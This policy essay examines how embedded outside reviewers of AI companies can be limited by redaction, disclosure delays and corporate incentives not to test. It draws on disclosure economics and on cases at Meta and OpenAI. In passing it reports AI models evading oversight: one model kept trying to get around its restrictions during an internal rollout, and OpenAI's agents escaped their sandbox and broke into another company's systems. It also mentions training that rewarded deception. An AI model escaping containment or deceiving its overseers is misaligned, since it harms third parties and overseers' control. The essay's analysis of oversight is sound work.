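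The word "simply" leaves OpenAI some room, because an unfavourable finding about an AI company is nearly always non-public too, which gives the company a second reason to remove it. Reviewers could test such a reason by asking whether the company would keep the same kind of fact secret if it were flattering. For example, OpenAI has published a reassuring figure for how little traffic its monitoring missed, so if a reviewer found a much worse one, OpenAI could hardly call it a trade secret. Reviewers could write this test into their agreements, and it would be easier to apply than an argument about motives.

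Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it agreed before it started not to publish results related to internal-only models. Apollo Research has not mentioned such a restriction in its own terms. Transluce's staff will study at least one internal-only model, so they may reach conclusions, good or bad for OpenAI, that the public will never read. Because of the agreement, OpenAI doesn't have to ask for a redaction or give a reason.

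This restriction covers models that outsiders have particular reason to worry about, such as the one that kept trying to get around its restrictions during OpenAI's limited rollout to staff. If Transluce found similar behaviour in January, it could report this to OpenAI and, in an unredacted copy, to the board's safety committee, but it could not tell the public as long as the model stayed internal. The restriction might be tolerable in a six-week pilot, but keeping it in the broader assessment planned for 2027 would defeat much of the purpose of having a reviewer inside the company.

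The agreements can also postpone publication. OpenAI lists "publication and responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols. Responsible disclosure comes from software security, where a person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and waits before telling anyone else, so that the maker can repair it before criminals read about it. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days.

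Delaying a finding is much better than deleting it, because the public eventually gets to see it. A delay works very well for a bug in a monitor, but less well for a finding such as "training rewarded deception", because an attacker can't do much with that information and the company probably can't fix the problem in three months.

Delays also do more harm when models change quickly. Transluce's six weeks should end around mid-January, so if a 90-day wait began then, its report would appear in mid-April. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, three months of progress now equals about six months at the old rate, so the report might well describe models that the company had already replaced. This makes a fixed limit important, because if the wait lasted until the company declared the problem solved, the company would choose the publication date.

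The table compares the terms of five pieces of work from 2026.

| Reviewer and work | What the company could do | What the reviewer could say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR, *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information; withdraw silently | METR noted redactions it judged highly relevant; nothing about withdrawals |
| METR, summary of tests on Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit the text before METR signed off | METR disclosed that Anthropic could edit |
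| METR, assessment of Anthropic's research, November | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research, pilot at OpenAI | Request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce, pilot at OpenAI | Request redaction of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

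### Can readers act on "something important was removed"?

The table's last column covers disclosure of limits, which is the reviewer's right to say publicly what the company refused or removed and how that affected the conclusions. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its pilot. The right lets a company keep information secret but prevents it from pretending that it withheld nothing. However, readers who learn that something important is missing still don't know what it was.

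Suppose 100 reviews all end in cautious, general conclusions. Twenty of the companies have a serious problem, and 18 of those remove important evidence. The other 80 have no serious problem, but they do have trade secrets, and 48 of them remove important evidence too. Readers then see 66 reports with a notice that something important is missing. Of those 66, 18 (27%) come from companies with a serious problem, compared with 20% of all 100 reports. Few regulators would open an investigation on that evidence, and few customers would change supplier.

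Readers learn much more if the notice specifies that the company removed the results of tests on its monitors. A company whose monitors did well has less reason to remove those results, so perhaps only 16 of the 80 sound companies do it, along with 18 of the 20 others. Then 18 of the 34 reports with this notice, or 53%, conceal a serious problem. These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer should negotiate harder over the wording of the notice than over many of the redactions. METR's table of missing evidence was the right idea for this reason.

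The reviewer could also say whether the withheld evidence is more or less worrying than the published evidence. A sentence like "The evidence we can't show made us more worried than the evidence we can" reveals no trade secret, and it would be one of the most useful in a report. Readers of METR's November assessment had to guess at this. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make publicly, which may be right.

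If the company hid the evidence from the reviewer as well, nobody outside can tell whether it is damaging. Shlegeris describes the dilemma this creates for reviewers. If they make their best guess about what they haven't seen, a company that is doing surprisingly badly gains by showing them nothing. If they assume the worst, their ratings will sometimes be wrong, and the company can tell its staff that the reviewers don't know what is going on. For example, AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies on safety, initially gave Google a poor rating for security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

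A reviewer can avoid part of the dilemma by reporting two conclusions, such as "we found no subversion in the records we saw, and we can't support any claim about the rest". This is accurate, but the company faces no penalty for withholding the other records if readers take the first conclusion as reassurance about them.

Disclosing a review's limits is most useful to people who can demand what is missing. Most readers can only lower their confidence in response to METR's table, but a legislator can use it as a list of things to ask for. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He urged Congress to ask for the full version, and to subpoena Anthropic to get it.

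The notices also cover less than they seem to, because a company can keep evidence from the public without redacting anything. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February report, METR had no specific redactions to comment on. But Anthropic had relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey, and had published only summaries of the survey's results. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying material.

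Reviewers can check a company's redactions by asking for both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document and comparing them line by line. Anthropic gave METR both drafts at the very start, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see exactly what the public version would leave out.

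## Why the prospect of exposure can lead a company to hide findings or not look

Readers of a redacted report must decide what to infer from the gaps. Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem for decades, and they initially concluded that a company gains nothing by withholding damaging information.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. Suppose five AI companies have tested their monitors, which catch 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of trial attacks. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost, and customers prefer better monitors. If every company stays silent, customers assume the average, 50%, so the company at 90% gains by publishing. The other four then average 40%, so the company at 70% publishes. The remaining three average 30%, so the company at 50% publishes. The last two average 20%, so the company at 30% publishes. Only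 the company at 10% is still silent, and customers can work out its figure.

Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked reliably, only the worst companies would have reason to resist disclosure, yet resistance is common. In 1998, for example, America's National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule that restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, treats sellers' failure to disclose as one of the field's main theoretical puzzles.

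### Why silence is often safe

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops if outsiders can't tell whether a company has any findings. If we add five companies that have never tested their monitors, and those monitors also catch 50% of attacks on average, the companies at 90%, 70% and 50% still publish. The silent group then consists of the companies at 30% and 10% and the five untested companies, and its average is (30 + 10 + 5 × 50) ÷ 7, or about 41%. The company at 30% does better by staying silent, because customers may take it for one that never tested.

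This hurts the five untested companies, since customers rate them at 41% when they deserve 50%. They would like to prove that they really don't know. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that no auditor a company hired could certify this, because the auditor couldn't discover what the company knows. A government has a better chance, since it can issue subpoenas and question people under oath. An embedded reviewer falls somewhere between the auditor and the government. The reviewer can't compel anybody to answer, but can search the test records and ask engineers what they have tried, which makes it harder for a company with a bad result to pass as untested.

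Publishing may also harm a company, for example by helping its competitors. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when it does, companies with middling news keep quiet along with those that have bad news. Take the original five companies and suppose that publishing harms each one as much as a drop of 25 percentage points in customers' estimates would. The companies at 90% and 70% still publish. The company at 50% would gain only 20 points over the average of the silent group, which is less than the 25 it would lose, so it stays silent. An AI company could face this kind of harm because the details of a monitoring test are useful to attackers.

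Some customers also never ask why a company is silent. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that companies have less incentive to disclose when even a small fraction of buyers always assume a product is safe.

In all these cases the company already has the information, but it can also choose not to acquire it. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied a seller who can test a product for free. If the seller may keep bad results secret, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding a bad result, which pushes the seller to disclose, as before. But if the law requires the seller to publish any test result, a seller who publishes nothing can plausibly claim not to have tested, so a rule meant to inform buyers can lead the seller not to test.

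Polinsky and Shavell extend this to companies that must pay to find out how much harm their products cause. If disclosure is voluntary, a company that investigates can publish good findings and withhold bad ones. If disclosure is mandatory, it must publish both, and a company that hasn't investigated is better off than under voluntary disclosure because customers no longer suspect it of hiding something. Both effects make investigating less worthwhile, so fewer companies do it. Earlier work by Joseph Farrell and by Shavell had made this point about incentives. Polinsky and Shavell added that voluntary disclosure can leave the public better off, since more companies investigate and more good news comes out, although it can also leave the public worse off.

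Even under mandatory disclosure, information is still worth something to the company in their model, because a company that knows its risk can set a better price. The company might decide that a test costs too much, but it would never pay to avoid learning its risk. For a company to do that, bad news would have to cost it more than good news earns it.

### The decision to look

Suppose a company is deciding whether to test for a serious flaw, which it would repair if it found one. It gains by looking if

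*p*(*H* − *F* − *R*) + (1 − *p*)*B* + *N* > *c*

where

- *p* is the chance that the flaw exists;
- *H* is the loss the company avoids by repairing it;
- *F* is the cost of the repair;
- *R* is the exposure cost, meaning what the company loses in reputation, lawsuits, regulation or sales when the finding becomes known;
- *B* is the credit it gets for publishing a clean result;
- *N* is what it would lose if people saw that it hadn't looked;
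- *c* is the cost of the test.

The figures in the table are invented and could be in millions of dollars. In every row the flaw has a 20% chance of existing, repairing it costs 10 and avoids a loss of 30, and the test costs 1.

| Situation | *R* | *B* | *N* | Net gain from looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A flaw becomes public; a clean result earns nothing | 40 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
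| A clean result also earns credit | 40 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| No credit, but outsiders notice that the company didn't look | 40 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

In the second row, the company would rather not know about a flaw it could repair at a profit. If there is no credit and no penalty for not looking, this happens whenever the exposure cost is above 15.

The credit of 10 in the third row restores the original gain exactly, because a 20% chance of losing 40 and an 80% chance of gaining 10 cancel out. Customers who judged evidence carefully would produce roughly this balance, since learning more can't be expected to lower their opinion of the company on average. This is why information keeps its value in Polinsky and Shavell's model. A company has reason to avoid looking when outsiders punish bad news more than they reward good news, after weighting each by its probability.

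AI companies probably lose more from a damaging finding than they gain from a clean one. A finding that a model deceived its overseers makes headlines, but few people read a report of no deception. A clean result also earns the company little if customers already assumed the product was safe. Lawsuits add to the imbalance, because a damaging report can help someone win money from the company, but courts don't award companies money for good reports.

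Whether looking is worthwhile also depends on how likely a flaw is. With a credit of 10, the net gain from looking is 9 − 30*p*, which is positive only if the company puts the chance of a flaw, *p*, below 30%. A company that suspects something is badly wrong will therefore avoid testing, so the companies that volunteer will tend to be those that expect to pass. Charnock and colleagues expect the same pattern in reviews arranged case by case, since a company may be keener to commission one when it expects a favourable result.

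Polinsky and Shavell point out that if companies have some idea of their own risk, a company's decision not to find out more suggests that its risk is above average. This inference is one source of *N*, but outsiders can draw it only if they know which tests the company could have run and didn't.

The calculation can hold even if managers aren't cynical, because *H* can include harm to other people if the company's leaders care about it. In the second row, looking becomes worthwhile once *H* is above 55. But a test that would be good for the company can still be bad for the manager who has to approve it. That manager may lose a promotion if the test delays a release, while the loss from an undiscovered flaw falls on the whole company, perhaps after the manager has left.

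### Hiding a flaw and not looking for one

A company that has looked and found the flaw can either publish the finding and lose *R* or hide it and risk being caught. It expects to lose less by hiding the finding when *R* is greater than the chance of being caught multiplied by the total loss from being caught.

Let the exposure cost be 40 again and the cost of being caught hiding a flaw be 100, with no credit for clean results. Without a reviewer inside the company, the chance of being caught might be 10%. The expected cost of hiding a flaw is then 10, less than the 40 from exposure, so the company hides what it finds. Looking is still worthwhile, because 0.2 × (30 − 10 − 10) − 1 = 1, so the company tests, repairs any flaw it finds and tells nobody.

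A reviewer with access to the test records might raise the chance of being caught to 60%. The company would then lose 60 on average by hiding a flaw and 40 by publishing it, so it would publish any flaw it knew about. But losing 40 on each finding gives the test a net value of −5, so the reviewer's access also leads the company not to run it.

This can happen even if the reviewer isn't very good. If the chance of being caught is only 20%, the company would still hide a flaw it knew about, but looking for flaws would now have a net value of −1, so it would prefer not to look.

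Not looking for flaws can be worse for the public than hiding them, because a company that finds a flaw may repair it even if it keeps the flaw secret. But when the repair is secret, other developers with the same flaw don't learn about it, and nobody independent checks whether the repair worked.

It is also harder to hold a company to account for not looking than for hiding what it found, because a hidden test result still exists somewhere and people remember it. If nobody ran the test, there is only a gap in the plan, which the company can explain, often truthfully, by a shortage of staff, computing power or time.

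A reviewer can also run tests, however. Suppose these tests will find the flaw, if it exists, with probability *r* even if the company does nothing, and that the company loses 60 if a reviewer finds the flaw first, because customers think less of a company that missed it. Not looking then costs the company 0.2 × *r* × (60 + 10 − 30), or 8*r*, on average, while looking costs it 5. The company is better off looking if the reviewer's chance of finding the flaw is above about 63%.

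A reviewer's effect therefore depends heavily on access. A company can lose the advantage of not looking for problems if the reviewer is able to design tests and follow up surprising results. If the reviewer sees only what the company has already recorded, keeping records becomes risky for the company, and the review does little to uncover problems that nobody tested for. OpenAI's terms, which list what each assessor may see, are closer to this second case, though METR and Transluce will do some testing of their own.

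### When a court orders a report handed over

Part of the harm from exposure comes from the courts, and a promise of confidentiality between a company and its reviewer offers limited protection against them. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of Capital One, an American bank.

In July 2019 Capital One discovered that someone had broken into its systems in March and taken personal information about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The next day it hired outside lawyers, who soon engaged the cybersecurity company Mandiant to investigate. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020), Mandiant delivered its report to those lawyers. The report later went to the bank's legal department, its board, its regulators, its auditor and about 50 employees who weren't lawyers.

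Customers sued and demanded the report. Capital One replied that it was work product, material prepared for a lawsuit that American courts generally let a party keep from its opponents. In May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand it over, and in June a district court upheld the order. The bank had failed to show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without the prospect of a lawsuit. Mandiant already had a contract to provide the same services, and the bank had first paid for the work from a budget for "business critical" expenses. The report's wide circulation also suggested that it served ordinary business needs.

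Capital One warned that the ruling would push companies to hire investigators who didn't know their systems, or to stop planning ahead with good ones. The court rejected the argument, saying a company could use different vendors, scopes of work or teams. Courts have since examined the purpose of such reports more closely, and Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* warns companies that superficial involvement by lawyers is often not enough.

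An embedded reviewer's papers would probably be even harder to protect. Mandiant investigated after a break-in, when lawsuits were likely, but most embedded reviews start before anything has gone wrong. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) explain in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that courts rarely protect routine security checks. After a 2015 breach, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to keep its technology audits from the previous two years out of the resulting lawsuit. The court ruled against it because such audits were a normal part of running the business, even though lawyers had supervised them.

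A reviewer's notes could end up in court even if the company had redacted the same facts from the public report. Their contract can require the reviewer to warn the company about a demand for records, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. But the contract can't override a court order.

Under the ruling, a company that wants to keep an investigation secret also has reason to have its lawyers bring in reviewers who are new to the company, and to show the results to few people. Embedded reviewers, by contrast, are useful partly because they already know the systems and can discuss their findings with the engineers who run them.

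### Quiet ways to avoid a damaging finding

Companies can usually act on these incentives without destroying anything. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks, and many described routine decisions that keep damaging information from being written down.

The simplest way to hide findings is not to write a report. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer got written reports in 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in fewer than 25% afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to record all the mistakes.

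Lawyers also shape the reports that do get written. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a server vulnerable. Recommendations particularly worry lawyers, because a company that receives nine and adopts three has given its opponents a list of six it neglected. Some lawyers have investigators deliver recommendations orally instead. Investigators complained that this doesn't work for technical advice, which may include thousands of network addresses, and that the people who heard it may soon leave the company.

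Sending the work through lawyers also has drawbacks. Many lawyers limit what investigators may discuss directly with the company's staff, and investigators said this made their work worse. They were also wary of suggesting tests beyond those the lawyers had requested.

A narrow scope can keep a problem from being found, even when the law requires testing. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules required bicycle makers to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire but not for poisonous smoke. An AI company could similarly invite a reviewer to test its monitors on its programming agent but not on the agents that run its experiments. The company wouldn't have to refuse anything, because the reviewer would have agreed to the scope beforehand.

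Companies can also use timing to hide or avoid damaging findings. One lawyer, faced with a terrible security assessment, told the investigators to leave it as a draft. Charnock and colleagues warn that a predictable schedule lets a company tidy its documents before a visit. The company could also put off an awkward test until the reviewer has gone. An exit clause can let a company withdraw and block publication after it has read the findings, and participants in METR's pilot in early 2026 could leave without the public hearing about it.

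Each of these can look like ordinary management from outside, because reviews need limits and lawyers catch careless wording. Charnock and colleagues observe that near misses are especially easy to leave out of a summary because they caused no harm, though they may reveal a serious weakness.

The interviews offer less support for the idea that companies avoid looking for problems. Most people Schwarcz and colleagues asked thought that fear of lawsuits deterred security checks more in theory than in practice, since preventing a break-in is worth far more than keeping an audit out of court. In the calculation above, *H* outweighs *R*. Some lawyers disagreed, and several said they tried to prevent or tone down assessments that made a client look bad. The evidence from cybersecurity therefore suggests that companies usually look for problems but are careful about what they write down.

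That is only partly reassuring, because outside lawyers and investigators see the checks that companies commission and may never hear of those that companies decide against. Schwarcz and colleagues did not interview companies' own general counsels, who would be more likely to know. Interviews also can't establish how common a practice is.

AI companies may also have less to gain from finding their flaws. A bank that leaves its customers' data exposed will itself suffer from a break-in, but when OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did suffer too, since it temporarily slowed its model development and reported great cost and delay to its research. But in a real catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and a company can't pay more in damages than it has. The *H* in its calculation could therefore be a small part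 of the total harm.

### Why volunteers can come off worse

Hosting a reviewer is voluntary, so the companies that agree to it take on the risk of exposure. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could burden well-meaning developers with reputational and legal risks while shielding those that stay out, and so discourage companies from hosting reviewers or giving them deep access.

Two hypothetical companies each have a 20% chance of having a serious flaw. One hosts a reviewer who will find and publish the flaw if it exists, and the other has no reviewer. If a published flaw does the company 40 units of harm and a clean report brings only 2 units of benefit, the host loses 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 2, or 6.4 units, on average from publicity alone. The other company loses nothing, even though it is just as likely to have the flaw and less likely to repair it.

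Anthropic could already look worse than a competitor because it let an outsider test its monitors. METR has published weaknesses that its tester found in them. As far as is publicly known, no outside reviewer has tested xAI's monitors from inside the company, so there is no similar list for xAI. A customer who only counted known faults would prefer xAI without knowing whether its monitors are better or much worse.

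Companies that volunteer to host reviewers learn about their own flaws and may earn a reputation for openness, particularly if they fix what the reviewer finds and say so. Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, probably gains more from this than most. These benefits may persuade a company that expects to do well, but they are much less likely to persuade one that expects to do badly, which is where the public most needs a reviewer. Requiring every developer to host reviewers would remove the advantage of staying out.

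### How should a reviewer score silence?

Reviewers can make silence less advantageous through the ratings they give companies that show them little. The monitoring example can provide rough numbers for Buck Shlegeris's choice between making a best guess and assuming the worst.

There, five companies had never tested their monitors, and those at 30% and 10% were hiding their results. The best guess for any silent company was 41%, below the 50% a naive reader would assume. An accurate guess therefore penalises silence somewhat, but the companies at 30% and 10% are still better off than if they published.

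Assuming the worst would mean rating every silent company at 10%, so the company at 30% would publish. Companies that hadn't tested would also gain more than twice as much from doing so. If silence is rated at 41%, an untested company that runs the test can publish any result above that, hide the rest and average about 59%, a gain of 17 points. If silence is rated at 10%, it would publish any better result and average 50%, a gain of 40 points.

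But until they test, five companies whose monitors catch half of all attacks are rated at 10%. Their engineers may know this is much too low and trust the rater less, as some people at Google DeepMind did over AI Lab Watch's security rating. Shlegeris suspects it would be hard to win support for ratings that assume the worst, but thinks it is plausibly worth trying.

Publishing two ratings would avoid much of the trouble. One would be the reviewer's best estimate of how safe the company is, and the other would count only what the company had demonstrated. In the example, a company that stayed silent would get 41% on the first and nothing on the second. Its engineers would have little reason to call the second rating false, since it would not be a judgment about the monitors. Journalists might still quote whichever number was more dramatic.

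The harsh rating is also fairer when a company could have shown the evidence safely. Google may have had good reason to say little in public about its security, because attackers read public documents. That reason is much weaker if the company can show the evidence to a reviewer in its own office, on its own laptop and under a confidentiality agreement. A company that refuses a reviewer's request under those terms deserves more suspicion than one that merely hasn't published the evidence.

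## What is known about firms that hid or stopped producing damaging findings

Outsiders mostly learn from leaks, lawsuits and accounts from former employees that a company has hidden a finding or stopped a study. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and makes virtual-reality (VR) headsets, has had all three, so it is the most useful case.

### Meta after the 2021 leak

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal Meta research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked. In one study, 32% of teenage girls said Instagram deepened the unhappiness they already felt about their bodies. Haugen told Congress in October that the company would be unaccountable as long as it hid its research. Fortune (2021) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded by promising to publish more of that research.

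The day after the Journal's story, Zuckerberg emailed senior executives that recent events had made him consider "whether we should change our approach to research" on social issues. New Mexico obtained the email after it later sued Meta, and Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of a 2026 story from The Verge, quotes it at length. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple didn't seem to study such harms and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought YouTube seemed to ignore such harms on purpose. He also complained that Meta was criticised more because it reported more child abuse material, which made the problem look worse on its platforms than elsewhere.

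Zuckerberg made much the same argument in public in October 2021. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, he warned that companies attacked for studying their effects on the world will learn that "it's safer not to look at all". He was partly asking for sympathy, but the email suggests he meant it.

His executives didn't want to stop the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice-president, called continuing "the responsible thing to do", though he suggested limiting the work to problems with a clear link to the use of Meta's products. Guy Rosen, who led work on platform safety, set out options ranging from centralising the teams that studied highly sensitive topics, to control who saw their work, to disbanding them and buying in research when needed. The executives recommended centralising. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company was proud of its "transparent,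 industry-leading research" and had used it to make improvements such as accounts with built-in protections for teenagers.

The email is strong evidence of how exposure affected Meta's leaders, because Zuckerberg wrote it within a day of the exposure and not for publication. It doesn't show how the new arrangements worked in practice, and the main evidence on that comes from Meta's researchers.

### What the researchers described

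On September 9, 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. They and four colleagues had earlier made a disclosure to Congress that included sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) described controls that Meta introduced after Haugen's leak. Researchers on sensitive subjects had to get a company lawyer to approve their plans, data and reports at every stage. Meta limited the questions they could ask, softened or removed findings, and had some recordings and notes destroyed. Sattizahn said it also had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

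One of Sattizahn's studies found that 44% of VR users reported experiencing harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Among women, 47% said such harm had caused them anxiety or stress. Sattizahn said Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his later research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know.

Savage was for a time the only researcher dedicated to studying whether Meta's VR software was safe for children. In *Hidden Harms* (2026), the official transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, she said she wished she could tell the senators what percentage of children came to harm in VR, but Meta had not let her do the research. Because nobody had measured that percentage, the senators could not demand it from Meta as they could a hidden report.

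Meta denies much of this. Its replies, and Sattizahn's answers to them, appear in Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*.

| Allegation | Meta's reply | Sattizahn's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta had evidence of sexual harm to young children erased | Privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without verified parental consent | The team did not interview the child or collect identifying details, and the mother had consented |
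| Meta restricted research on young users | It had no blanket ban on research about children under 13 | The researchers never alleged a blanket ban |
| Lawyers controlled projects and changed results | Lawyers could not approve or reject projects, and never edit results | With rare exceptions, lawyers edited every report he published after Haugen's leak |
| Meta avoided learning about harm in VR | It had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022 | The six researchers did many of those studies, under the restrictions they described |

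The number of studies is weak evidence, because a company could approve 180 and still forbid the question that mattered most. Meta's point about privacy is better, though a company can have a real duty to delete children's data and also find that duty convenient. One way to judge its motive is to check whether it looked for a lawful way to learn the same thing, and Sattizahn says his team had already found one.

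Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the memory of Sattizahn, who has a grievance because Meta dismissed him in 2024. Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, made public a letter that quotes a Washington Post report on a 2023 message. In that message, a Meta lawyer advised a researcher to avoid collecting data that showed children using its VR devices, "due to regulatory concerns". Another U.S. Senate letter cites guidance that surveys could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. These two documents come closest to showing that a company avoided learning something, which is much harder to prove than that it hid what it knew.

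The letter Grassley released was from lawyers for two of the anonymous researchers, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge. The lawyers say that Meta dismissed both in 2026 in retaliation, after telling them to avoid research that could make the company liable under children's privacy law. They say Meta told DeFriez that it had eliminated his job in a reorganisation, and they expect it to give Sevedge the same reason.

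### The study of leaving Facebook

In a 2020 project called Mercury, which began before Haugen's leak, Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to internal documents described in The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Lawyers for American school districts suing Meta allege in a court filing that the company then called off further work and dismissed the results as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about it. They also allege that an employee insisted privately that the results were valid, and that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

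Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. That is possible, since people who know they have given up Facebook may report feeling better because they expect to. But Meta could have designed a better study. Outside academics ran a much larger experiment with Meta around the 2020 American election, and it too found that people who left Facebook felt better, though only slightly. The documents behind the filing were not public in November 2025, and Stone accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotations.

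If Meta did bury this study, the 2021 leak can't have been the cause, because the study came first. Fear of bad publicity may still have played a part, but a company can have that fear even if no outsider has seen its research.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury awarded the state $375 million after finding that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. In August a trial opened in California, where lawyers for 29 states accused Meta of covering up research that showed Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). One internal document described teenagers as "hooked", according to the Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). The highest court in Washington, D.C., also refused to cancel orders that Meta hand over some communications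 about its research on young users (Law360, *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*). In October Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reported on newly unredacted documents. According to those documents, Meta had rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health and had set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to declining mental health.

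Another company could learn from this that misleading the public is expensive, but also that research creates evidence that can be used against it. New Mexico argued that Meta knew about the harm while it called its platforms safe, and a company that had never studied the harm would have been harder to accuse of knowing. Both lessons are correct, and which one a company acts on probably depends on whether courts and regulators also punish it for failing to look.

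### Did OpenAI hold back economic research?

The evidence about OpenAI is much thinner. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four sources close to the situation, that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* says the research included data on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had reportedly left over the conflict.

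One of the researchers who quit OpenAI was Tom Cunningham, an economist. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the scope of the economic research team, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

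These articles, and others such as *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* (Landymore), all draw on Wired, so they amount to one press report with mostly anonymous sources. None of them identifies a finished study that OpenAI refused to release. The team did publish an estimate that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. According to Gizmodo, the team's head reported to OpenAI's chief of global affairs, whose job includes public policy. A team in that position has an obvious reason to prefer good news, but a company may also hold back a gloomy forecast because the forecast is weak.

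Former OpenAI employees had already made similar complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety there, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most kinds of work). He also said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, left in 2024 and said that the constraints on publishing had become too much for him. He said that OpenAI reviewed its publications from many angles, which could be ordinary caution at a famous company.

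In 2026 OpenAI started a programme to support outside research on AI's economic effects, with proposals judged on criteria such as rigour and feasibility. The programme could partly answer the complaint by producing unwelcome findings that OpenAI doesn't control. But it doesn't reveal what OpenAI's own economists have found and not published.

If accurate, the Wired report shows that OpenAI published less and perhaps steered its staff toward topics more favorable to the company, but not that it avoided safety tests. Cunningham now works on evaluation methods at METR, which reviews OpenAI, so his experience may make METR more alert to unpublished findings. Reviewers should also disclose this kind of history.

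### Surgeons and pollution monitors

Cases like these reach the public because somebody complained, so they can't show how common the behaviour is. Heart surgery provides better evidence, because some American states published surgeons' results and others did not.

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) used the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in those two states with changes elsewhere. Because surgeons can turn down risky patients, the study covered everyone who had a heart attack as well as those who had surgery, so that it included the people surgeons avoided.

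After the report cards began to be published, the patients getting bypass surgery in the two states were healthier than before, relative to those elsewhere. Surgeons also did more bypasses, mostly on less ill patients. Some patients benefited, because the sickest became more likely to go to hospitals suited to them. But on balance costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially among the sickest. The study concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

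A surgeon judged by death rate has a reason to turn away high-risk patients. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year, each with a 2% risk of death, expects two deaths. Accepting five more patients with a 20% risk raises the expected number to three and the death rate to about 2.9%. The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see dangers that the adjustment misses.

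AI companies could do something similar by offering reviewers the models they expect to do well. The surgeons' response was limited because they still had to operate to earn a living, whereas a company can often skip a test and sell the model anyway.

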